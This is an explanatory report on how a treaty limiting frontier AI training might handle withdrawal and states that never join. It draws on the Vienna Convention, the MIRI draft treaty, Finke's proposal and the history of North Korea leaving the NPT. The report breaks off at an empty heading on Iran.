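# Withdrawal clauses and responses to non-parties in international agreements on frontier AI

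## Withdrawal, non-parties and the three model treaties

A treaty's withdrawal clause sets out whether a member state may leave, on what grounds and with how much notice. Treaties also have to deal with states that never join. An agreement to limit frontier AI (the most capable AI models of the day) would face both problems. Some advocates of such an agreement think they would be unusually severe, because one state outside the limits could endanger everyone inside them.

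No binding international agreement on frontier AI exists as of December 2026. The most detailed text so far is a model treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit whose researchers expect catastrophe if anyone uses present methods to build AI far beyond human ability. They concede that the political will for such a treaty is missing. Evidence of how states behave has to come from older treaties, and three are especially useful: the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), the Montreal Protocol on ozone-destroying chemicals, and the Ottawa Convention on landmines.

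### Whom a treaty binds

The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), which sets out the rules for treaties, defines a party as a state that has consented to be bound by a treaty and for which the treaty is in force. For most large treaties, a state consents by ratifying after it signs, which often requires a vote in parliament. A state that has signed but not ratified is only a signatory, and its one real duty in the meantime is to avoid defeating the treaty's object and purpose. A non-party is any state that the treaty does not bind, whether it never joined or joined and left. Some non-parties hardly matter, such as a landlocked country that ignores a fishing treaty. A holdout is a non-party that never joined and whose conduct does matter.

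Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention, a treaty creates neither duties nor rights for a non-party without that state's consent. Consent to a duty must be express and in writing, but silence normally counts as consent to a right. A treaty rule can also bind non-parties if it becomes customary international law, the unwritten law that grows out of what states do and accept as obligatory. A cap on AI training has clearly not reached that point.

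Under Article 34, the parties to an AI agreement could not oblige a non-party to stop training a model, but they could oblige each other to stop selling it chips. Most measures that treaties use against non-parties are likewise duties that the parties owe one another. The UN Charter governs the use of military force against non-parties.

The United States, one of the two countries that matter most to any AI agreement, signed the Vienna Convention but never ratified it, so it is not a party. This changes little in practice, because the United States accepts much of the convention as customary law. LegaCarta's *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, an entry in a database of trade-related treaties, describes the text as codifying customary law that already bound states.

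### How a state may leave

Article 54 of the Vienna Convention lets a state leave a treaty either under the treaty's own withdrawal clause or at any time if all the parties agree. A state that stops participating without meeting the clause's conditions is still a party and is probably in breach.

Under Article 56, a treaty without a withdrawal clause is presumed not to allow withdrawal, unless the parties evidently meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw. A state that has such an implied right must give at least twelve months' notice. The wording was a compromise, as the legal scholar Laurence Helfer recounts in *Terminating Treaties* (2012). Humphrey Waldock, who prepared one of the drafts, wanted to list types of treaties that would continue indefinitely if they had no withdrawal clause, including disarmament treaties. His colleagues could not agree, so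 they dropped the list and kept the vague phrase about the treaty's "nature".

North Korea tested the rule in 1997, when it tried to leave the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a human rights treaty with no exit clause. The UN Human Rights Committee concluded that it could not. The UN Secretary-General also concluded that it could not, but because exit needed the consent of every other party. North Korea seems to have accepted this, and in 2000 it submitted its overdue report under the treaty. An AI agreement that said nothing about exit would be open to the same dispute, with much more at stake. Agreements without an exit clause are not rare. Helfer cites a random sample of 142 agreements, mostly bilateral, in which 60 per cent had an exit clause but fewer than half of the security agreements did.

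A party may also seek to withdraw under Article 62 by arguing that circumstances have fundamentally changed. The parties must not have foreseen the change, the original circumstances must have been an essential basis of their consent, and the change must radically transform the obligations the state still has to perform. A state cannot rely on a change caused by its own breach. This argument would be hard to make under an AI agreement, because everyone who joined would expect the technology to move quickly, and even a breakthrough that surprised a government would be hard to describe as unforeseen. The state would also have to notify the other parties of its reasons and, except in cases of special urgency, wait at least three months for objections.

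### How often states leave

Helfer (2005) counted 1,547 exits from multilateral treaties registered with the United Nations between 1945 and 2004. States ratified such treaties 32,021 times in the same period, or roughly 21 ratifications for every exit. Only 191 of the 5,416 multilateral treaties concluded after 1945, or 3.5 per cent, had seen even one exit. Exits therefore cluster in a few treaties that go badly for many members at once. The rate of exit relative to the growing total of ratifications stayed level or fell slightly over the last fifty years of the count.

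Helfer's figures exclude threats to leave, exit notices revoked before taking effect, and treaties with no express exit clause. But they include many routine exits, as when a state leaves an old labour convention because it has ratified the new version. The average is therefore a poor guide to how a security treaty with two or three indispensable members would fare.

Newer counts cover withdrawals from international organisations rather than from treaties in general. The political science site Good Authority reports 387 withdrawals between 1914 and 2022, by 127 countries from 90 organisations, with no rise over the past 10 to 15 years. United Nations University (2026) also finds no upward trend, and adds that most threats to leave do not end in withdrawal. It finds that organisations usually survive a withdrawal, but that the departure of a founding member raises the risk that they cease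 to exist, which is directly relevant to AI agreements.

### Three treaties and their outsiders

The NPT entered into force in 1970. Five states that already had nuclear weapons (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) promised not to pass them on, and all other members promised not to acquire them, in return for access to peaceful nuclear technology. The parties extended the treaty indefinitely in 1995. Scher and colleagues give its membership as 191, the usual figure, which still includes North Korea even though it announced its withdrawal. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and all three built nuclear weapons.

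The Montreal Protocol of 1987 commits its parties to phase out chlorofluorocarbons and other chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Its 198 parties now include every member of the United Nations, as well as the European Union. But China and India stayed out for the first few years, when the founding parties had already agreed to restrict trade with non-parties.

The Ottawa Convention of 1997 bans the use, stockpiling, production and transfer of anti-personnel mines. About 160 states belong to it, after five European members left in 2025 and 2026. The United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan never joined, so the ban has never covered several of the world's largest armies.

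The damage one non-party can do varies greatly among the three treaties. Landmines hurt people near where they are laid, so a country that lays them does no harm to a party on another continent, although a party next door may feel exposed. Ozone loss is global, but it grows with the quantity of chemicals, so a small producer outside the Montreal Protocol would do little harm and only a large one could undo the treaty's results. A new nuclear power is more dangerous because it can threaten its neighbours with destruction and tempt them to build their own weapons. Even so, the NPT has survived four such cases.

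Scher and colleagues think a single artificial superintelligence, meaning an AI capable of planning and carrying out humanity's destruction, would be as dangerous as a mass thermonuclear exchange, whoever built it. On that premise, an AI agreement would have to work without a single failure, a standard none of the three treaties has met. Someone who thinks the main danger is misuse, which grows as more states acquire powerful models, would find the NPT a much closer match and could accept a few holdouts. How harshly a treaty should treat non-parties depends heavily on which of these views is right.

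### Why so few states matter, for now

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. It is only a proxy for what the model can do, but an inspector can estimate it before training, when nobody can reliably predict the model's abilities. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024, took about 3×10²⁴ FLOP to train. Nvidia's H100 chip, the usual unit of computing capacity, performs just under 10¹⁵ operations a second at half precision, a common number format in AI. One H100 running at full speed would have needed about 96 years to perform that many operations.

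Developers run thousands of AI chips in parallel, and the supply chain for these chips is very narrow. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft treaty notes that Nvidia designs most of them, the Taiwanese firm TSMC fabricates them, and TSMC depends on machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. Skilled people are also scarce. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers. Most frontier developers, the companies or state projects working at or near the leading edge, are in the United States or China.

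This concentration makes a small founding group plausible, but it may not last. Writing in 2025, Scher and colleagues guessed that an American pause alone would give about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a joint US–Chinese pause, unenforced elsewhere, would give perhaps a couple of years. They also cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given ability threefold each year. At that pace, the requirement would fall by a factor of 243 in five years, and many more countries could then become holdouts worth worrying about.

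### The MIRI draft

The MIRI draft starts with two members, the United States and China, and other states join later. The two founders make up an Executive Council that decides by consensus and can add members to itself. Each founder can also veto decisions of the Coalition Technical Body, which tracks chips and adjusts definitions. Unusually, the council can amend the treaty on its own authority. Under the default rule in the Vienna Convention, an amendment does not bind a party that has not accepted it. A state that joined later would be agreeing in advance to any amendments the United States and China made, and if it disliked one, its main remedy would be to leave.

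Its limits work as follows:

| Activity | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Training run above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |
| Further training of an existing model above 10²³ FLOP | Prohibited |
| Training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Needs advance approval and monitoring |
| Training run below 10²² FLOP | Free |
| Chip cluster above 16 H100-equivalents | Only in declared, monitored facilities |

Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and would take around a week to reach 10²² FLOP. The prohibition would immediately constrain developers, who had already trained between 50 and 100 models above 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. Scher and colleagues call all these numbers best guesses that negotiators should revisit.

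Under Article XV of the draft, a party may withdraw if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests, wording also found in arms control treaties. It must give 12 months' notice and, during that time, give up or disable its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment. Most withdrawal clauses require nothing comparable, and the authors acknowledge that they found no close precedent.

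Articles I and XII would affect states outside the agreement. Article I reserves supervised AI infrastructure for parties and obliges them to help, or at least not hinder, reasonable efforts to stop superintelligence projects elsewhere. Article XII permits sabotage, seizure of chips and, as a last resort, military strikes, against both parties and non-parties. The parties would agree not to treat such an attack as aggression, but non-parties would not have agreed to this.

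An AI treaty would need Taiwan's cooperation because Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, but its disputed status would probably keep it from joining a treaty that China had founded. Scher and colleagues suggest copying Taiwan's nuclear arrangement. Taiwan is outside the NPT but declares itself bound by the treaty's principles, and it admits international inspectors under a three-way agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency.

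### Where diplomacy stands

Governments are far from agreeing to any such treaty. After a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi in September 2026, the United States announced a bilateral AI dialogue and a channel for AI incidents, according to Axios. The two presidents discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke, in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026), reports that Trump spoke of agreement on "joint guardrails" without giving details, while the Chinese account included a call for AI to stay under human control. Neither meeting produced a binding limit on training or chips. In MIRI's sketch of a path to a treaty, secure channels between officials come early, and negotiations over verifiable limits follow them.

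AI companies have also made proposals. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and the company argue for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, describes the plan as an agreement among AI labs, with safeguards before each step up in capability. Also on 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that his company would delay the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks.

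The law of treaty withdrawal does not apply to a pledge among companies or a delay by one of them, because neither is a treaty. OpenAI's plan would not bind a lab that declined to take part, and Anthropic's delay restrains only Anthropic. Unless a government made such commitments law, a company could drop them without the grounds or notice that a withdrawal clause requires of a state.

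## Why an agreement might allow members to leave

A right to withdraw lets a state lawfully and permanently end its own treaty duties without the other parties' consent. *Exiting Treaties* (Helfer, 2005) points out that a state that withdraws announces its departure and opens itself to scrutiny, while states that break a treaty often do so in secret. Withdrawal and breach also lead to different sanctions and different damage to a state's reputation. Withdrawal does not excuse violations the state committed before it left.

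Treaties have several other ways to loosen a commitment:

| Tool | Effect | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal | One state leaves for good | Canada gave notice in 2011 that it would leave the Kyoto Protocol on climate change |
| Escape clause | One state sets aside some duties for a time but remains a party | World trade rules allow temporary barriers when imports seriously injure an industry |
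| Suspension | The treaty stops operating for a time between some or all parties | A party may suspend a treaty after another party's serious breach |
| Reservation | One state excludes or changes particular provisions for itself when it joins | Caribbean states left a human rights treaty and tried to rejoin with a reservation on the death penalty |
| Expiry date | The treaty ends for everyone unless the parties extend it | New START, a US–Russian nuclear treaty, ran for ten years plus a five-year extension |

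The average agreement has a withdrawal clause and an end date but no escape clause, according to *(Re)discovering the continent* (Koremenos, 2016), which draws on a random sample of treaties registered with the United Nations. Negotiators can trade these tools off against each other. Members of a short-term treaty, for instance, have less need of an easy exit.

### The case for a way out

A government that signs an AI agreement cannot know whether its rivals will comply, how fast the technology will advance, or whether the danger it fears is real. The argument for an exit right assumes that governments will not accept a commitment that could burden them without limit. If so, some governments will refuse a permanent treaty but would join one they could leave if things went badly. In *Flexibility in International Agreements*, Helfer compares an exit clause to an insurance policy and adds that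 it can also persuade states to accept stricter duties than they otherwise would.

The assumption about open-ended commitments is the weaker part of the argument. Nearly every state has joined the United Nations, whose Charter has no withdrawal clause. Helfer attributes the omission partly to the drafters having seen Germany, Italy and Japan leave the League of Nations. But the most powerful founders did get another form of protection, a veto in the Security Council.

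An exit right can make a state willing to join an agreement it would otherwise refuse. Suppose, for illustration, that staying out of an AI agreement is worth 0 to a state, and joining is worth 10 if the agreement holds. If a rival breaks out by building the forbidden AI, the state loses 40 if the treaty still binds it, but only 10 if it can leave in time to respond. At a 30 per cent chance of breakout, joining without an exit right is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 40 = −5, so the state refuses. With an exit right, joining is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = +4, so the state joins.

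| Chance of breakout | Value of joining without an exit right | Value of joining with one |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 | 8 |
| 20% | 0 | 6 |
| 30% | −5 | 4 |
| 50% | −15 | 0 |
| 60% | −20 | −2 |

The exit right therefore changes the state's decision only when the chance of breakout is between 20 and 50 per cent. If the chance is lower, the state would join even without the right, and if it is higher, the state would refuse even with it.

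This result depends heavily on the state leaving in time. If it has only a 50 per cent chance of doing so, its expected loss from a breakout rises from 10 to 25. At a 30 per cent chance of breakout, joining is then worth −0.5, so the state again refuses to join.

Whether a government needs an exit right to join also depends on what it expects from staying out. A government that expected a payoff of −20 from an unrestrained AI race would join even without an exit right, because −5 is better than −20. Governments that are already very alarmed about AI therefore need an exit right least, and it is more useful for persuading doubtful ones.

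The example also assumes that the state would keep obeying the treaty after its rival had broken out. A government that would break the treaty at that point gains less from an exit right, which would spare it only the penalties and lost reputation that come with a breach.

### How an exit right can weaken an agreement

An exit right applies to every party, so including one may raise the chance of breakout. In the example, joining is no longer worthwhile if that chance rises above 50 per cent, but a smaller increase can also leave the state worse off. At a 10 per cent chance of breakout, a permanent agreement is worth 5 to the state. If adding an exit right raised the chance to 30 per cent, the agreement would be worth only 4, and the state would be better off without the clause.

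Helfer describes two ways an exit right can undermine cooperation. States may leave, or credibly threaten to leave, whenever compliance becomes expensive or inconvenient. States that would rather cooperate also have less reason to invest in a treaty if they expect their partners to quit. Under an AI agreement, a party with such doubts might keep chips and staff ready for a quick restart, which would alarm everyone else.

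Threats to leave can also be a bargaining tool. In the 1970s and 1980s the United States left the International Labour Organization and UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific body, and withdrew its funding. It pressed both to change and later rejoined them. In the 1990s the United States and the European Communities forced developing countries to accept a package of new obligations by leaving the old world trade agreement and joining its successor. An AI agreement that depended on the United States and China, as the MIRI draft does, would be especially vulnerable to such threats, because either country could threaten to end it by leaving.

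In Helfer's view, making exit very hard may stop states from agreeing at all, or lead them to violate the treaty when compliance becomes unexpectedly burdensome. The practical problem is finding conditions that deter casual exit without driving away members that want some protection.

### What negotiators have chosen

Koremenos and Nau (2010), in *Exit, No Exit*, studied how treaties set the conditions for withdrawal, using the random sample of 142 agreements that Helfer cites, drawn from the UN's published treaty collection. Security agreements often lacked an exit clause, but human rights agreements almost always had one.

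A treaty can delay withdrawal in two ways. A waiting period prevents states from announcing an exit until a set time after the treaty starts. A notice period runs from a state's announcement until its exit takes effect. The Kyoto Protocol had both, with a three-year wait and a year's notice.

Koremenos and Nau expected longer notice periods in treaties with an "enforcement problem", where each party would gain by cheating while the others complied. They expected longer waiting periods in treaties with a "commitment problem", where a government wants to lock in a policy that it may later be tempted to abandon. Helfer reports that their data supported both predictions. Koremenos concludes more broadly that states design treaties rationally, fitting the details to the problem they are trying to solve.

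An AI agreement would have both problems. Each side could gain by training secretly, and a later government might want to abandon limits its predecessor accepted. By this logic, the agreement should have long notice and waiting periods. But the study describes what negotiators wrote, not whether the clauses worked. Most of the sampled agreements were also bilateral, and few probably had stakes like those of an AI treaty.

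In *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement signature preferences*, Peacock, Morin and Tremblay-Auger (2020) tested whether exit terms attract members, using 619 environmental treaties. Their baseline was treaties that required exactly 12 months' notice. Between 2004 and 2014, the odds that a state would sign a treaty were roughly half the baseline if it had no notice period (a group that includes treaties with no exit clause), about a sixth of the baseline if the notice period was shorter than 12 months, and about eight to eleven times the baseline if it was longer.

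In the decade before 2004, states seem to have liked being able to withdraw from treaties, as long as no member could do so quickly. This fits the insurance argument, but the evidence is limited. Only about 2 per cent of the treaties required more than 12 months' notice, and in that decade such long notice made states less likely to sign.

### Putting a price on flexibility

Escape clauses raise a similar design problem. *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* (Rosendorff and Milner, 2001) analyzes it with a mathematical model of trade in which two governments repeatedly decide whether to keep trade barriers low. In any single round, each government does better by cheating, but both do better if they cooperate than if they both cheat. In every round, an unpredictable shock, such as a surge of imports, changes how hard domestic firms press for protection, and therefore how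 much the government would gain by cheating.

Without an escape clause, the governments sustain cooperation by threatening to end it forever after a single act of cheating. Let P be the average value of a round in which both cooperate, N the average value of a round in which both cheat, and δ the weight a government puts on the next round relative to the present one, between 0 and 1. The threat works against every shock only if

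δ/(1 − δ) × (P − N) > the largest possible gain from cheating once.

If P − N is 2 and δ is 0.6, future cooperation is worth 3. A shock that made cheating worth 6 would permanently end the agreement.

An escape clause lets a government openly raise its trade barriers for one round, pay a penalty and then return to cooperation. If the penalty is too low, governments use the clause constantly and the agreement achieves little. If it is higher than the future of the agreement is worth to them, they quit when a severe shock comes. Rosendorff and Milner prove that, when two governments face political uncertainty, some agreement with an escape clause leaves both at least as well off as an agreement without one. Governments pay the penalty voluntarily to preserve their reputations, so an institution only has to confirm that they paid. The clause also makes the original agreement easier to reach,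 because the first division of gains is less final.

Rosendorff and Milner's model of escape clauses in trade agreements fits limits on AI training badly. A government can lift a trade barrier after a bad year, but a state that used an escape clause for one forbidden training run would still have the trained AI model afterwards. Rosendorff and Milner note that the American–Soviet SALT agreements on nuclear arms had no escape clauses. Their argument about the consequences of using an escape clause does apply to withdrawal, though. An exit without consequences invites threats to use it, and one with overly severe consequences may tempt a state to cheat instead.

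### Finke's proposal for an AI agreement

In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) applies these considerations to a cap on training compute signed by China and the members of NATO. The agreement would last five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the cap, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic changes to society. If the parties could not agree on the conditions by then, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. A party could also withdraw early because of extraordinary events, with four months' notice.

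Finke includes this exit right largely because a state outside the agreement might reach the frontier. This reasoning is sound within its limits. A party can already suspend or end a treaty in response to another party's serious breach, but a state that never joined cannot breach it, however dangerous its AI programme becomes. The parties would need another lawful way to leave.

Finke would omit the exit right if no such state existed, citing the relative success of the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited warships, and the controversial withdrawals from the NPT and the US-Soviet Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty. But the naval treaty is a poor example of success without an exit right. Any party could end it after about 14 years with two years' notice and without giving a reason, as Finke's appendix explains, and Japan did so.

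The ABM Treaty also weakens the case for omitting the right to withdraw. When the United States left, thirty years after signing in 1972, President George W. Bush said that the treaty hindered defence against missiles from terrorists and "rogue" states, none of which were parties. A threat from outside can thus appear long after signature, though in AI it could appear much sooner. If algorithms keep improving at the pace that Scher and colleagues cite, many more countries could come within reach of the frontier during Finke's five-year term. An agreement that faces no dangerous outsider at first could face one before its first renewal, so it seems safer to include the right from the start. Including it need not lead to departures. Finke finds that no state has withdrawn from the Biological Weapons Convention or the Montreal Protocol, although both allow it.

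Everyone can tell when a fixed five-year term has ended, and governments are used to expiry dates. But the date would not show whether advanced AI had become safe to build, which Finke ranks as the most important test. Developers who expected the agreement to lapse could spend its last years preparing to expand, and they would know exactly when to lobby against renewal. If an extension needed every party's consent, any one of them could in effect leave at the five-year mark by refusing. Finke suggests that a chosen subset of the parties could decide on the move to the next phase instead.

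### If only one side complies

Some critics reject such agreements with or without an exit right. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, published by the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue that American law would hold American companies to an AI treaty's limits, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure that Chinese developers ignored them. They cite Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles and the Soviet record on nuclear arms control. They also argue that China is behind in AI and would gain from slowing everyone else down. They would rather the United States deny China chips and expertise and develop AI as fast as possible.

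An exit right answers part of this objection. A law-abiding government needs one to respond lawfully when another member cheats, while a government willing to cheat has little use for it. But the right helps only if the law-abiding government discovers the cheating. In the worked example, a government that fails to detect a breakout loses 40 whether or not it has the right to leave.

The disagreement is therefore largely about verification, which Dodge and Hochberg call almost impossible. They point out that the same model can draft a legal brief or a phishing campaign, with nothing for an inspector to see. They add that computing time and model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, are hard to inspect or cap.

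Supporters of a compute cap reply that inspectors could count chips and check how developers use large clusters, without having to judge what a model was for. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, note that researchers consider compute detectable and quantifiable because it is a physical resource with a concentrated supply chain. Dodge and Hochberg's own policy relies on the same concentration, since the United States could not deny China chips without tracking where they go. They acknowledge that export controls leak. In February 2025, for example, Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers that allegedly contained restricted Nvidia chips. Such leaks would undermine their policy as well as a treaty.

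This reply only partly answers the critics. A cap on training compute would not stop progress through better algorithms and data, as Finke acknowledges. Chip counts would have to include smuggled and domestically made chips as well as declared ones, and inspectors would need access to data centres in China. If China refused that access during negotiations, the critics' prediction would look much more plausible, and the United States would have good reason not to sign.

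## Grounds for leaving: the Non-Proliferation Treaty and North Korea

North Korea is the only state that has announced it was leaving the NPT. It did so under Article X.1, the treaty's withdrawal clause, after inspectors found signs that it was hiding plutonium. The MIRI draft copies the clause's test for leaving, so evaluating the draft requires knowing how the test came about and how it worked in practice.

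### What Article X.1 requires

Article X.1 gives each party, "in exercising its national sovereignty", the right to withdraw if it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject matter have jeopardised its "supreme interests". It must give three months' notice to every other party and to the UN Security Council, and the notice must describe the events.

The treaty defines none of these terms. *Going, Going, Gone?* (Evans 2021), a legal study of whether Iran could leave the treaty, concludes that everyday friction between states would not count as extraordinary events. But the events need not be unforeseeable, which makes the clause easier to use than the Vienna Convention's rule on changed circumstances. "Supreme interests" presumably means a state's security, given the treaty's subject.

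Most of the wording comes from the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, in which the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union gave up nuclear tests everywhere except underground. The British and Americans first proposed a list of specific grounds. According to Nielsen and Simpson (2004), in *The NPT Withdrawal Clause and its Negotiating History*, the negotiators discussed three:

- another party had broken the treaty;
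- a non-party had set off nuclear explosions that might endanger the withdrawing state;
- someone had set off such explosions and nobody could tell who.

Under the same proposal, a state that wanted to leave could have called a conference of all the parties to assess the situation. Bunn and Timerbaev (2005), an American and a Soviet who helped negotiate the NPT, recount in *The Right to Withdraw from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT)* that the Americans expected China to stay out and start testing above ground, which it did in 1964. The Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, did not want a clause that alluded to China. He also held that any state could drop obligations that had come to threaten its supreme interests. The negotiators settled on "extraordinary events", which covered China without alluding to it, and dropped the list and the conference.

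The NPT kept this formula and also required a withdrawing state to notify the Security Council and state its reasons. The United States and the Soviet Union later used a similar clause in the ABM Treaty.

| Treaty | Notice period | Who must receive notice | Statement of reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban Treaty (1963) | 3 months | All parties | Not required |
| NPT (1968) | 3 months | All parties and the Security Council | Required |
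| ABM Treaty (1972) | 6 months | The other party | Required |

Brazil objected to involving the Security Council because some of its members might not belong to the treaty. Romania thought a state's reasons for withdrawing were its own business. The Soviet delegate replied that a withdrawal could affect international peace, and that the Council should hear the reasons from the state itself.

Other governments tried without success to change the grounds for leaving. Brazil wanted to let a state leave over circumstances that "may arise", as well as those that had already arisen. Nigeria wanted the text to name the case in which a neighbour's refusal to join upset the local balance of power. Egypt argued for narrower grounds, such as a violation by another party or a transfer of nuclear weapons between other states.

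Nearly all these proposals concerned a state that left because of something another state had done. Nielsen and Simpson conclude that the negotiators gave little thought to a state that withdrew without such provocation. The negotiators seem to have given even less thought to a state that withdrew after breaking the rules itself.

### How North Korea left

North Korea called the NPT unequal and stayed out until 1985. It joined because the Soviet Union, under American pressure, made membership a condition for supplying four nuclear power reactors. Although the treaty allows 18 months, North Korea took until 1992 to conclude the agreement that let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) apply safeguards. These are the inspections and accounting that check whether a state is diverting nuclear material to weapons.

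*The Role of Detection in Nuclear Non-Proliferation Regime* (Peh and Park, 2026) describes evidence that North Korea had separated plutonium more often than it declared. North Korea said it had separated plutonium from used reactor fuel once, in 1990, and had obtained about 90 grams. Inspectors visited six times between May 1992 and February 1993 and took samples from the sealed boxes in which technicians had handled the material. Americium slowly builds up in separated plutonium as one of the plutonium isotopes decays, so the ratio of the two elements shows when the separation took place. The samples pointed to three rounds of separation between 1989 and 1991. IAEA officials estimated that North Korea had 7 to 14 kilograms of plutonium, enough for one or perhaps two bombs.

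American satellites had spotted camouflaged waste sites, and the waste there would probably have shown how much plutonium North Korea had made. North Korea refused to let IAEA inspectors see two such sites, and refused again when the agency invoked its right to a special inspection.

On 12 March 1993 North Korea gave notice that it would leave the NPT. It cited Team Spirit, a joint American and South Korean military exercise, and what it called the bias of the inspectors. In April the IAEA's board found North Korea in breach of its safeguards agreement and referred the case to the Security Council. The United States, Britain and Russia questioned whether North Korea's reasons for leaving qualified as extraordinary events. In May the Council adopted Resolution 825, which only called on North Korea to reconsider and to honour its commitments. Bunn and Rhinelander write in *NPT Withdrawal* that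 China had refused to support anything stronger.

Talks with the United States followed. On 11 June, one day before its withdrawal would have taken effect, North Korea suspended the withdrawal for "as long as it considers necessary". Article X.1 does not provide for suspending a notice. North Korea then claimed a "unique status" under the treaty and denied that it had to admit inspectors.

In October 1994 the two governments reached the Agreed Framework, under which North Korea froze its plutonium production in return for energy aid and other concessions. The deal broke down in 2002, when American officials said North Korea had admitted to a secret programme to enrich uranium, the other route to a bomb. North Korea ordered the inspectors out on 27 December. On 10 January 2003 it lifted the suspension of its 1993 withdrawal notice. It argued that all but one day of the three-month notice period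 had already run, so its withdrawal would take effect the next day.

The Security Council responded in April 2003 with a statement of concern. China and Russia preferred negotiations. The Council did not impose sanctions until North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. After a second test, in 2009, it adopted Resolution 1874, which demanded that North Korea retract its announcement and return to the treaty "at an early date".

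Lawyers and governments still disagree about whether North Korea left the treaty. North Korea says it left on 11 January 2003. The legal scholar Masahiko Asada puts the date at 10 April 2003, three months after the second announcement. If the flaws in the notice made it invalid, North Korea is still a party and has been violating the treaty for more than twenty years. Evans thinks Resolution 1874 tacitly accepts the withdrawal, since a state can only "return" to a treaty it has left. But the resolution also demands that North Korea retract its announcement, which could suggest that the matter was still open.

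### What the inspections achieved

Peh and Park reject the view, common among critics, that North Korea proves the NPT failed. They argue that neither the treaty nor the IAEA has the power to punish anyone, so a fairer test is whether the two expose violators. By that test the system worked, because the IAEA, an independent agency, had caught North Korea in a false declaration. Resolution 825 could rest on that finding rather than on American intelligence. The finding also helped bring about the Agreed Framework, which delayed the weapons programme.

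Peh and Park's case is convincing for the plutonium but weaker for what came later. The Agreed Framework largely confined inspectors to the frozen facilities, and the uranium programme went ahead where they could not look. Peh and Park acknowledge this and two failures elsewhere. The IAEA missed Iraq's weapons programme before 1991, and an Iranian opposition group, rather than inspectors, revealed Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz in 2002. Inspectors seem to do well at sites they can visit but much worse when a government hides a whole site.

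Exposure alone is also a low bar for judging a treaty. A system that detected one state after another building a bomb, but stopped none of them, would meet it, though Peh and Park present exposure as only one measure of success. The value of exposure depends on how much time it gives other governments to act and whether they use it. In North Korea's case, 13 years passed between the IAEA's finding and the first nuclear test, and diplomacy froze plutonium production for about eight of them. An AI agreement might give governments far less time. If one forbidden training run could end in catastrophe, as Scher and colleagues believe, exposing it would help only if someone could stop it before it finished.

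### Who judges the reasons

Lawyers disagree about whether anyone can overrule a state that says its supreme interests are in jeopardy. Joyner (2012), in *What if Iran Withdraws from the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty?*, argues that nobody can. Under the treaty, a party may leave "if it decides" that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests, and it must describe the events "it regards" as having done so. In Joyner's view, this wording leaves every part of the test to the departing state. The only limit is the general duty to act in good faith, which rules out a pretext. Other states and the Security Council may criticise the reasons but may not reject the withdrawal.

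The American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty in 2002 supports this reading. President Bush cited changes in the world rather than any single extraordinary event, and no government, including Russia's, disputed that the United States was entitled to judge for itself. In 2007 American officials also conceded that the NPT gives no one the power to stop a withdrawal whose reasons seem "frivolous or improper".

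Bunn and Timerbaev read the withdrawal clause as a limited right. They ask why the drafters would have required a statement of reasons to the Security Council if nobody was to judge it. They find North Korea's reasons inadequate. American military exercises with South Korea were routine and had not led North Korea to withdraw before, and the United States had removed its nuclear weapons from the South in 1991. They also argue that the inspectors' alleged bias was unrelated to the subject matter of the treaty. This last argument is weak, because inspections are how compliance with the treaty's central promise is checked.

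Bunn and Rhinelander argue that the UN Security Council may delay, attach conditions to or prohibit a withdrawal that could threaten peace, and may authorise force in response. This power comes from the UN Charter, so the Council would have it even if Article X.1 of the treaty did not mention the Council. The Council can use it only when there is a threat to peace, however poor the state's reasons for leaving. A state with a weak excuse and no weapons programme could therefore leave unhindered, while the Council might order a state with good reasons to stay.

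Joyner has the better argument about the withdrawal clause itself, and Bunn and Rhinelander have a good one about the UN Charter. Neither argument would have made much difference in North Korea's case, because the Security Council can act only with nine of its fifteen votes and no veto from a permanent member, and China was unwilling to act in 1993 or 2003.

The requirement to give reasons for withdrawal did not stop North Korea from leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Ahlström's *Withdrawal from arms control treaties* compares its exit with the US withdrawal from the ABM Treaty and finds neither government's arguments persuasive. Neither country had suffered any consequences when the study was written, before the sanctions of 2006. An important difference is that the United States left so that it could build something the treaty banned, whereas North Korea had already broken its obligations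 when it left.

### Iran's threats to leave

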